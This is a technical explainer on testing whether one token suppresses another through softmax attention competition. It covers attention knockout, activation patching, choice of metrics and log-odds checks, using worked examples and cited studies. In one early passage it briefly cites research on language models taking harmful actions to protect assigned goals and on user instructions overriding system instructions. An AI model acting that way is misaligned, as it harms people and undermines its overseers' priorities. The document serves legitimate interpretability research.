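# Testing whether one token draws attention away from another: attention knockout, pattern patching and recomputed attention

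## How one token can weaken another by taking its attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, the network mixes in information from earlier positions, in proportions that it computes for each text. These proportions add up to one, so when one token's share grows, the combined share of the others shrinks. A token can therefore weaken the influence of other tokens on the prediction without contributing anything that contradicts them. Researchers test for this suppression by intervening on a model as it runs. They block attention from one position to another, replace the proportions with those from a different text, or change something early in the network and measure whether the proportions shift.

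Competition for attention matters to people who study competing tendencies inside models, such as the conflict between pursuing an assigned goal and avoiding harm in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026). A tendency can lose because something opposes it or because too little of its signal reaches later computation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative case in which a user's instruction prevailed over a conflicting system instruction that should have had priority. Attention was concentrated on the user's text, especially in the later layers.

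### From tokens to answers

Every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token itself), and each layer adds its results to it:

$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{0} + \sum \text{attention outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers read what earlier layers wrote to it. The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately, so only the attention layers move information between positions.

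An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output. Consider one head and one query position, the position whose vector the head is updating. The tokens it can attend to are its sources. From the residual stream the head computes a query vector for the query position, and a key vector and a value vector for each source $j$:

$$q = W_Q\,x_{\text{query}}, \qquad k_j = W_K\,x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\,x_j$$

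The matrices $W$ are fixed after training. Query and key together settle how much attention the source gets, while the value settles what the source passes on. The match between query and key is the attention score, a dot product divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_l}}$$

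The weights are positive and sum to one. All the weights of one head, with one row for each query position, make up its attention pattern. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, which one more matrix maps back into the residual stream:

$$o = W_O \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Each term $a_j v_j$ is a source's message.

At the end the model computes a logit for every possible next token $y$, by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector $r_y$ that belongs to that token. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Because everything in the residual stream is a sum, each source's direct contribution to a logit separates out, if one ignores a rescaling step called layer normalization:

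$$\text{contribution of source } j \text{ to } z_y \;=\; a_j \times \big(r_y \cdot W_O v_j\big)$$

Interpretability researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. It has two factors, the amount of attention and the effect per unit of attention. A source can lose influence if either one shrinks.

The softmax computes a token's attention weight by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so more attention to one position necessarily means less for others (*DnA*, 2026). Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. The ratio of two weights depends on those two scores alone: $a_i/a_j = e^{s_i - s_j}$. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend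 to a given token. They evaluate the whole row of weights each time, because the token's attention depends on its score relative to those of the competing tokens.

All this holds for standard softmax attention, but not for every kind of attention. Linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, drops the softmax and so removes the competition between tokens. *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) argues that this is why linear attention has trouble picking out the best match among many good ones. Other designs keep the softmax but add a null option to the denominator. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) shows that the total weight on real tokens can then fall below one, so a token may lose weight without any other token gaining it.

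### A head with three sources

For example, one query position might attend to three sources: an opening token, a source A that favours answer A, and a source B that favours answer B. Only differences between scores affect the attention weights, so we can set A's score to zero.

| Source | Score $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Weight | Effect per unit of attention | Contribution to answer A | Contribution to answer B |
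|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token | 1.61 | 5 | 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | +6 on answer A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 1.39 | 4 | 0.4 | +5 on answer B | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 10 | 1.0 | | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Answer B has the higher logit, 2.0 against 0.6 for A. If these were the only two candidates, the model would give B a probability of about 80%. A has the stronger effect per unit of attention, 6 against 5, but its logit is lower because it gets only a quarter of B's attention weight.

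The opening token in the example takes half the attention and does nothing with it, which is common in real heads. Such a token is called an attention sink: a token, often the first, that receives much attention from many query positions whatever the content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so when no source is relevant to the query, the weight can go to a token that carries little information without doing harm. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink as a dedicated place for this spare attention, but the first token still drew substantial attention in several heads.

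The zero effect in the table is a simplification. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

### Three ways for B to count against A

Suppose a researcher suspects that B's presence hurts answer A. At least three mechanisms would fit.

B could send an opposing message, with a value vector that pushes answer A's logit down directly. If B subtracted 1 from that logit per unit of attention, its weight of 0.4 would lower the logit from 0.6 to 0.2 with every attention weight unchanged. Heads that write such messages exist in trained models. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in a grid of digits under row, column and box constraints, and finds heads that attend to digits already placed in one part of the grid and lower the logits of those same digits. Replacing the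 output of one such head, specialised on columns 4 to 6, with its average raised the suppressed logits by 1.43, while control logits fell by 0.17. More attention from these heads means more suppression, so a large attention weight doesn't prove that a source token raises any answer's logit.

Crowding out shrinks A's message without contradicting it. B's high score increases the softmax denominator, so A's weight falls even though A's own score is unchanged. B is the competing source and A is the displaced source. Suppose the example text is changed so that B scores the same as A. The three exponentials are then 5, 1 and 1, the total is 7, and A's weight is 0.143 instead of 0.1. Answer A's logit is 0.86 and answer B's is 0.71, so answer A now wins. When B's score returns to 1.39, answer A's logit drops back to 0.6. Most of the weight B gains comes from the opening token, which falls from 0.714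 to 0.5, while A loses only 0.043. Crowding out reduces the weight of every other source by the same proportion, so the ratio of A's weight to the opening token's stays at 1 to 5.

Something close to this happens in long documents. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, hid one relevant passage among distractors in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Easy distractors repeated a filler sentence, and hard ones were on topic but did not contain the answer. If $p$ is the share of hard distractors, the weight on the relevant passage is

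$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are what the distractors would add to the denominator if all were easy or all were hard, and $c$ is what the remaining text adds, each measured against the relevant passage. Since $b$ is much larger than $a$, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that retrieve information from the context, the relevant passage outscored easy distractors by about 7 to 10 and hard ones by only 2 to 3. The average gap of 5.83 between those margins makes one hard token count for about 340 easy ones ($e^{5.83}$). At a share of 10%, hard distractors would already supply some 97% of all that the distractors add to the denominator. Note that they scored lower than the relevant passage. A competing source need not beat the displaced one; many weak competitors will do.

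Accuracy followed a similar curve. In one setting, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's total accuracy loss came within the first 10% of hard distractors. This is good evidence that crowding out is large enough to matter, though Gao and colleagues measured both scores and accuracy without blocking attention to the distractors to see whether accuracy recovered. The gap also shrank from 8.0 to 4.1 as the hard share grew from 1% to 90%, so the scores changed with the context, whereas in the pure case only the competition changes. When they sharpened the softmax, which in theory favours the relevant passage, accuracy got worse. They attribute this to the model having learned to work with the ordinary softmax.

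In score lowering, the third mechanism, A loses weight because something reduced A's own score. An earlier component reads from B and writes to the residual stream at the query position or at A, which changes the query or key so that the two match less well. Suppose A would have scored 1.39 without that component, the same as B. The exponentials would be 5, 4 and 4, and A and B would each have a weight of 0.308. Answer A would lead by 1.85 to 1.54. The component lowers A's score by 1.39, which gives the starting row of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. B's weight rises from 0.308 to 0.4 even though its score hasn't changed.

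GPT-2 small, an older and closely studied model, seems to work partly in this way. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Late attention heads called name movers attend from the last word to the earlier names and copy one of them. Four other heads, the S-inhibition heads, place on average 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their output changes the name movers' queries so that the first "John" gets less attention, which means that one mention of the name weakens the other. The paper confirmed this route by replacing what the four heads contribute to those queries and comparing the attention before and after. Because a query affects every score in its row, the lower weight on "John" could still come from a lower score for "John", a higher one for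 "Mary", or both.

The same model also has opposing messages. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes its negative name movers, heads that also attend to the earlier names but lower the logit of the correct one. So one short sentence can trigger both kinds of mechanism in different heads.

Crowding out and score lowering are both suppression via redistribution, because they weaken A by reducing the attention it receives. An opposing message is not, because it works through B's value and would still counteract A even if A's weight never changed. The starting row alone is not enough to distinguish crowding out from score lowering, since both histories above end in exactly the same weights and logits. Distinguishing them requires a comparison with another state of the model.

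### What a fixed pattern leaves out

An attribution divides an output among the parts that produced it. Attribution methods for transformers usually hold the attention pattern fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a thought experiment with two runs. The first run records every head's pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns in place of whatever the heads would compute. In the attention-only models they study, the logits then become a linear function of the tokens, and each token's contribution is a term in a sum. This simplicity is a large part of the method's appeal. Attribution graphs such as those in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also hold attention patterns fixed.

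Apply it to the example. Answer A's logit is

$$z_A = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$$

B's term is zero, so the attribution gives B no effect on answer A. Scaling or deleting B's value leaves answer A's logit at 0.6, because that value does not affect the logit. But if the query position could not attend to B, A's attention weight would rise to about 0.17, raising answer A's logit.

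The two results do not contradict each other. B acts on the output by two routes, through its value and through its key, and fixing the pattern cuts the route through the key. Writing out A's weight makes this plain:

$$a_A = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_{\text{open}}} + e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

B is there, in the denominator. A fixed pattern replaces the whole fraction with the number 0.1, and nothing that happens to $s_B$ can show up any more. If the weights are free to respond, a small rise in B's score changes A's weight at the rate

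$$\frac{\partial a_A}{\partial s_B} = -a_A\,a_B = -0.1 \times 0.4 = -0.04$$

Answer A's logit therefore falls at a rate of $6 \times 0.04 = 0.24$ per unit of B's score, whereas the frozen-pattern attribution gives zero. The same rise in B's score increases B's own weight at a rate of $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and answer B's logit at a rate of 1.2. The gap between the two answers' logits thus widens at a rate of 1.44. Only a sixth of that comes from attention taken from A, and the rest comes from the increased weight on B's own message.

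Looking at scores as well as values does not fully solve this. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break each score down into the features that produced it, but they note that this does not directly explain the pattern, which "involves competition between the attention scores at multiple context positions". Why a head attended to one token may depend on why it did not attend to another, and their method cannot automatically identify the inhibitory effects that matter.

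A researcher also can't treat a zero as a sign of hidden suppression. The opening token, which is the attention sink, gets zero for both answers too, and it competes for attention more strongly than B does. A small rise in its score would lower answer A's logit at a rate of 0.3 and answer B's at a rate of 1.0, since B has more attention weight to lose. Raising the opening token's score would therefore narrow B's lead, while raising B's score would widen it, yet a frozen-pattern attribution gives both tokens zero for answer A.

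## Setting up the test: comparison prompts and measurements

To test whether token B takes attention from token A, a researcher needs a comparison prompt in which B doesn't compete, and must choose which positions and heads to examine and which quantities to record. A poor choice of any of these can make A seem to regain attention when it hasn't.

### A text without the competitor

One can delete B, mask it (leave it in place but hide it from later positions), or replace it with a neutral word. In the running example, deleting or masking B raises A's weight from 0.1 to 0.167, while a neutral word with a score of 0 raises it only to 0.143.

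So B lowers the attention on A by 0.067 compared with an empty slot, but only by 0.043 compared with an ordinary word. The second number is the relevant one for claiming that B in particular draws attention away, because any word in B's place would have taken some. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, even says that the comparison prompt "essentially defines the task".

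Deleting B also shortens the text, which can matter more than B's absence. Gao and colleagues gradually removed passages from 131,000-token contexts. As the contexts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by almost the same amount whether they removed hard distractors or random passages, so most of the gain came from the shorter context.

Masking tokens preserves the prompt's length but can itself reduce accuracy. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in up to 32,000 tokens of filler. Neutral filler barely reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy while it stayed visible, but masking the same filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points. Liu attributes this drop to the long gaps that masking leaves between positions, which did not occur in training. Masking one word leaves only a tiny gap, so the problem mainly concerns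 long passages.

A neutral replacement avoids both problems. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked models about one image while also showing them irrelevant ones. Five irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, and five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2, so about 10 points of the drop came from what the images showed. A replacement that seems neutral is still worth checking. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

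The replacement should have as many tokens as B. Many interventions copy activations from a position in one run to the same position in another. If B is one token long and its replacement is two, every later word moves by one place and the copies land on the wrong words. In many models the attention score also depends on the distance between query and source, so the shift alone can change the attention. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) keeps the token length equal in all four of its tasks to keep positions aligned. Where equal length isn't possible, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, match spans of tokens that have the same role in each prompt.

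It also helps to put A before B. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so A's key and value cannot depend on B, and any change in A's score must come from the query.

Some early work made the comparison text by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words, which is a bad idea for questions about attention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small's name movers, the heads that copy the right name in sentences about Mary and John. These heads normally place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping one name for the other kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Noise spread the attention out, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. A researcher could easily mistake this disruption for a change in competition.

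The result from a single pair of texts also depends on accidents of wording. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", a third of the total difference between the two answers in that example. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged cancels this bias. The same method works for A and B.

### Copying activations between the two texts

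The two texts can also be used for interventions. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text and saves its activations, then runs it on the other text and overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones. By convention, the text that shows the behaviour under study is called clean, and the text that lacks it is called corrupted. Here the behaviour is suppression, so the text with B is clean and the text with the neutral word is corrupted.

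The direction of copying determines what patching tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "denoising" for copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying the other way, called "noising", tests whether the activation is necessary for it.

Suppose two earlier heads both read B and lower A's score, and either one is enough. If the researcher copies one head's output from the text with B into the neutral text (denoising), A's weight falls and the head looks important. If the researcher copies the head's neutral output into the text with B (noising), nothing changes because the other head still lowers the score, so the same head looks irrelevant. If suppression required both heads, denoising either one would do nothing, and noising either one would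 end the suppression. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model, that how much a part can do when patched in does not bound how much the model loses without it, or the reverse. It's therefore worth patching in both directions.

Even a full recovery may not identify the part that suppresses A. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts with contradictory examples and avoids patching for this reason. If a head encodes the conflict, replacing its activation with the one from a conflict-free prompt removes the conflict, so later heads have nothing left to resolve. Similarly, replacing B's earliest representation with the neutral word's would restore A under any of the mechanisms.

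### Which position and which heads

The competition may happen at query positions before the last token, which is where the model predicts the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, Huynh and colleagues found that the last position kept more than 90% of its attention on text. Five irrelevant images raised its attention to images only from 3.6% to 5.1%, so measuring this position alone would have revealed hardly any competition. At the words of the question, however, the relevant image's share of the attention to images fell from 0.57–0.66 with one irrelevant image to 0.23–0.39 with five, depending on the benchmark.

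Liu chose the eight heads that attend most to the evidence in a short context. This is a reasonable start, but a large attention weight doesn't show that a head matters. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. They compared where the model attends to the names with where interventions change its choice. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73 across layers but 0.01 across heads. They had also predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of the network, but they found the effect in layers 14 to 17 of 28, so it is safer to sweep all layers than to guess.

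If a researcher picks heads because A's weight falls in them, some of that fall will be due to chance, and measuring it on the same prompts will make it look like a real effect. Gao and colleagues picked their retrieval heads using 50 samples and took measurements on another 150. Khan and colleagues chose components using two sets of questions and tested them on two others.

### What to record

The first measurement to record is the attention weight on A, summed over its tokens if there are several. This weight alone is weak evidence about the answer. In Liu's experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of the correct answer barely fell until the weight on the evidence had dropped to about 0.35, then fell steeply.

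The second is A's contribution to the head's output, measured by its effect on answer A's logit. In the example, this is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The two factors, A's weight and its effect per unit of attention, should also be recorded separately because they can move in opposite directions. If A's weight rose to 0.143 while its effect per unit of attention fell from 6 to 4, the product would fall slightly, to 0.57, even though A received more attention.

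The third is the logit of answer A alone. Researchers more commonly report the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference because it ignores parts of the model that raise both logits equally, such as a head that boosts all names. They advise against probability, which can hide parts that harm the right answer. In one of their tests, the corrupted text had already pushed the right name's probability down to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their method could barely detect a change that small, and it missed one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so they advise checking each answer separately.

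For a test of competition, that warning describes the normal case. Any comparison that removes B also removes B's own message:

| State | Weight on A | Logit of answer A | Logit of answer B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| B's message removed, weights unchanged | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| B replaced by a neutral word | 0.143 | 0.86 | 0 | +0.86 |
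| B deleted | 0.167 | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

In the second row, the difference changes by 2.0 and the model switches its answer, although A gains nothing. With the neutral word, the difference changes by 2.26, and only 0.26 of that is A's gain.

*For What Reason?* (2026), which studies how models tell causation from contrast, still uses a normalized logit difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also measures the log-probability of each answer. But log-probabilities have the same defect here, because probabilities must add up to one. If there were only two candidate answers, answer A's probability would rise from 20% to 65% in the second row of the table.

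In Liu's main result, contexts with at least one statement giving a rival code for the same key lowered the correct code's log-probability far more than contexts without one. The attention weight on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in this loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. This is consistent with crowding out, but a rival statement also raises the probability of its own code, which lowers the correct code's log-probability even if the evidence keeps all its attention. Liu didn't intervene on the attention, so the result can't separate the two effects.

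A single logit is also an imperfect measure because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the right answer's logit against the mean of all four options. In a test of competition, this would make answer A's score depend on answer B's logit. If B's logit fell by 2.0, the mean would fall by 0.5 and A would seem to gain 0.5. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary avoids this almost entirely, because one answer among tens of thousands of tokens barely changes that mean.

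One-token answers are the easiest to handle. For longer answers, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. This is better than scoring only the first token, but it brings back the problem with log-probabilities.

### The log-odds check

These measurements can show that A lost attention. Distinguishing crowding out from score lowering takes one more quantity, which needs a third source $k$ besides A and B. Since the ratio of two weights in the same row depends only on their own scores, its logarithm is the difference between those scores:

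$$\ln\frac{a_A}{a_k} = s_A - s_k$$

B's score does not appear. In the theory of choice, this property is called odds independence, meaning that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available (*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, 2020).

With the opening token as the reference, the log ratio for the starting row is $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. Under pure crowding out, the log ratio for the neutral text is $\ln(0.143/0.714)$, also −1.61.

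Suppose that B also triggers a component that lowers A's score from 1.39 to 0. In the neutral text that component is inactive, so the three exponentials are 5, 4 and 1, and A's weight is 0.4. The log-odds are $\ln(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$. When B returns, they fall to −1.61. This shift of −1.39 equals the drop in A's score, even though B's own score also rose.

The check has to be done head by head. *Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar log-ratio to find what a model looks at in an image. It proves that a term which adds equally to a token's score under both prompts cannot change how a head ranks the tokens, and notes that this may not hold if the heads are averaged first. For example, suppose a second head gives the opening token, A and B exponentials of 1, 5 and 1 in both texts. Averaged over the two heads, A's log-odds against the opening token are 0 in the neutral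 text and +0.24 in the text with B. A seems to have gained on the opening token, although neither token's score changed in either head.

For the same reason, published averages are only suggestive. The shares that Huynh and colleagues report imply that the relevant image got about 1.3 to 1.9 times as much attention as the irrelevant one when there was a single irrelevant image, and about 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as the average irrelevant image when there were five. The relevant image's share fell a lot, but its ratio to the average irrelevant image did not, which looks more like crowding out than score lowering.

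The reference token's score can also change. A's log-odds against reference $k$ shift by $\Delta s_A - \Delta s_k$, so if the opening token is the reference, a rise of 0.5 in its score lowers A's log-odds by 0.5 even when A's score stays the same. It's better to use several references. A's score has probably dropped if its log-odds fall by the same amount against all of them, but if they fall against only one, that reference's score has probably risen. References should come before B in the text, because later tokens may have attended to B, which could change their keys. The scores of all the references could still rise together, and the attention weights alone can't distinguish this from a fall in the scores of both A and B. The scores before the softmax can, so they are worth saving too. In very long texts, these scores may be the only usable measurement. At 128,000 tokens, Gao and colleagues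 found that many attention weights were too small for the computer to represent, and used the scores instead.

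## Blocking a single query-key edge

The most direct test hides B from the query position and checks whether A's influence rises. An edge is one query position's access to one source in one head. A researcher blocks it by changing its attention score just before the softmax:

$$s'_j = s_j + m_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if source } j \text{ is blocked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

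Because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the blocked source gets no attention weight and adds nothing to the query's attention output. Language models already use a mask of this kind to hide later tokens from earlier positions, so the intervention, called attention knockout, only adds entries to that mask.

To run a knockout, a researcher chooses which sources to block, for which query positions, and in which heads and layers. Each query position must keep at least one source, since the softmax is undefined if every score is minus infinity. The model computes everything after the blocked scores as usual, and the researcher compares the output with an untouched run's. In the example, blocking B changes this one head exactly as deleting B did, raising A's weight to 0.167 and answer A's logit to 1.0. In a whole model, blocking B and deleting it have different effects, because a blocked B is still in the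 text and any position outside the blocked set can still attend to it.

### The original experiment

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the method to find out how a model completes sentences like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They studied GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on 1,209 and 1,199 such queries. The models completed all of these correctly. The knockout stopped the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the remaining words, which express the relation. In their notation,

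$$M^{\ell+1,\,j}_{rc} = -\infty \quad \forall j \in [1, H]$$

where $M$ is the mask, $r$ is the query position, $c$ is the source, and $j$ runs over all $H$ heads of a layer. They blocked a window of 9 consecutive layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, moved the window through the network, and recorded how much the answer's probability changed.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the prediction's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and information about the subject later. Most of the subject's information came from its final token. In GPT-2, the prediction usually remained when only that subject token was left unblocked, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when only a different subject token was.

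Geva and colleagues use "source" for the position that reads and "target" for the position it reads from. Some later papers reverse the two terms, as this report does.

### Looking for a rise

Geva and colleagues blocked edges and checked whether the prediction got worse, to find where needed information travels. In the running example, blocking A would lower answer A's logit from 0.6 to 0. This would show that A reaches the answer, but not whether B suppresses A. Testing for suppression requires blocking B and checking whether A's influence rises.

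Looking for a rise after a knockout requires different examples from looking for a drop. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) uses knockouts to trace audio and visual information through models that process both. Like Geva and colleagues, it keeps only questions that the model answers correctly, so that accuracy can fall. Suppression is easier to see in questions that the model gets right without B and wrong with it. But accuracy on a set made up entirely of wrong answers can only improve, and almost any disturbance that changes the answers will correct some of them. The researcher therefore also has to count how many correct answers the same knockout makes wrong.

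Suharitdamrong and colleagues measure the effect of a knockout by the relative change in the answer's probability, $(p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}})/p_{\text{base}}$. This can't fall below −100%, but it can be very large when $p_{\text{base}}$ is small. With two candidate answers, blocking B in the example raises answer A's probability from 20% to 73%, a relative change of about +270%. Most of this comes from the loss of B's own message, so answer A's logit is again the better measure. A's attention weight is not evidence here, because it rises in any row where the knockout removes a source with nonzero weight.

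Blocking a token other than B can also raise answer A's logit. Blocking the opening token instead leaves exponentials of 1 for A and 4 for B, which doubles A's weight to 0.2. Answer A's logit rises to 1.2, compared with 1.0 from blocking B, although answer B's logit also doubles, to 4.0. In real models, Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token typically lowered the answer's probability a lot, whichever word it was. When they left the first position open and blocked only the rest of the subject, the largest drop shrank from 60% to 40%. A test should therefore never place B first in the text, and a knockout of a long passage should leave the first token open.

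### Which heads

Blocking an edge in every head finds an effect wherever it occurs. It also removes anything useful that some heads read from B, which can hide a gain in others. Blocking a single head avoids this but may miss the effect, because other heads can produce the same effect.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) blocked attention only in selected heads. They found that putting the irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" before a question about the capital of Germany lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. They then ranked heads by how much each one attends to the irrelevant text, multiplied by how much its direct contribution to the right answer shrinks. For each model they selected about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads that also retrieve useful evidence. On four other tasks, blocking the last position's access to the context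 in the selected heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant material. Blocking the top twenty heads, including those that also retrieve evidence, recovered only 30.5%. So a small recovery from a broad knockout doesn't prove that B was harmless.

### Which layers

Blocking the edge in a single layer often has little effect, because information from the same source may reach the query position in an earlier or later layer. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation words in only one layer of GPT-2, the answer's probability hardly changed. The effect grew as they widened the window of blocked layers to as many as 21. A wide window locates the effect only roughly and disturbs more of the computation. Khan and colleagues use four-layer windows and move them two layers at a time.

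Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, first block all layers, then single layers, and then windows of three, five and seven layers. They suggest that the information probably travels through many layers if blocking all of them is destructive but blocking any one window has only a mild effect, and that a narrow window probably contains a bottleneck if blocking it causes a large drop.

For suppression, the choice of layers also determines which mechanism the knockout can undo. Suppose that the example's head is in a late layer. Under crowding out, B acts only there. Under score lowering, an earlier head at the same query position also reads B and writes something that reduces A's score from 1.39 to 0. The table gives A's weight in the late head after each knockout:

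| Edges to B blocked in | A's weight under crowding out | A's weight under score lowering |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Late layer only | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Early layer only | 0.1 | 0.308 |
| Both layers | 0.167 | 0.444 |

A knockout in the late layer gives the same result under both mechanisms, and under score lowering it misses most of the suppression. Blocking the early layer distinguishes the two mechanisms in this simple case. In a real model, the early head might instead raise B's score, in which case blocking that head would also increase A's weight. The log-odds check can distinguish these cases.

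### Routes through other tokens

B's content can also reach the answer without the last position attending to B. In the audio-visual models that Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied, information from a video moved into the words of the question in the middle layers, then to the last position in later layers. Blocking the direct edges from the video to the last position had little effect.

The attention weights were misleading about this route. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the last position's attention to video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high through the last layer. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues masked the video from that layer onward, accuracy stayed at 42.24%. Hiding both video and audio from all text tokens gave an accuracy of 42.52%. The attention had gone to a few visual tokens that act as attention sinks.

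In text models too, a prefix can affect the last position indirectly. Kukreja and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the irrelevant prefix in every head of the middle third of the network, which raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. They then left those edges open and replaced the same heads' output at the last position with their output from a run without the prefix. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of their five models. The prefix had therefore changed the heads' output in ways that blocking their direct attention to it could not undo. One likely reason is that the question's tokens had already attended to the prefix.

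If blocking a direct edge has no effect, that is only weak evidence against suppression, because B may compete with A elsewhere. If they compete at the question's words, the researcher has to block attention from those words to B. If B comes before A, attending to B may also have changed A's key, and only blocking A's attention to B can reverse that.

### While reading the prompt or while answering

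A model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. A one-token answer is predicted from the last position of the prompt, so a knockout during prompt processing covers all the attention that affects it. With longer answers, each new token can still attend to B unless the knockout continues during generation. A knockout only during generation is also incomplete, because the representations of other prompt tokens may already contain information from B.

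Shi and colleagues tested both stages in models that control robots. On a set of multi-step household tasks, the model π0.5 normally succeeded in 93.5% of trials:

| Edges blocked in all layers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| Text to actions, during generation | 39.0% |
| Between images and text, during prompt processing | 0% |
| Both of the above | 71.5% |

Blocking the instruction during generation harmed the normal model but helped a model whose text and images had never mixed to recover, plausibly because text representations formed without the images had misled the part that chooses actions. This is a real recovery from a knockout, but it is hard to interpret as the removal of a competitor that was suppressing something in the normal model. On the other three sets of tasks, adding the second block lowered success slightly or substantially. Shi and colleagues treat knockout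 as a test of what a model needs under one particular intervention and warn against equating the failures it causes with natural ones.

### Distractor images

Huynh and colleagues have made the fullest search for recovery so far. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about one relevant image, shown either alone or with five irrelevant ones. They asked each question several times with the answer options in rotated order, and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. The model got 2,323 questions right with the relevant image alone but wrong with all six images, and got another 4,118 right in both conditions.

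They then blocked four sets of edges in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers, in each case while the model processed the prompt:

| What the knockout hides | Broken answers restored | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors from every other position | 56% | 5% |
| Distractors from all text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| Everything earlier from each image | 10% | 57% |
| Distractors from the last position only | 3% | 2% |

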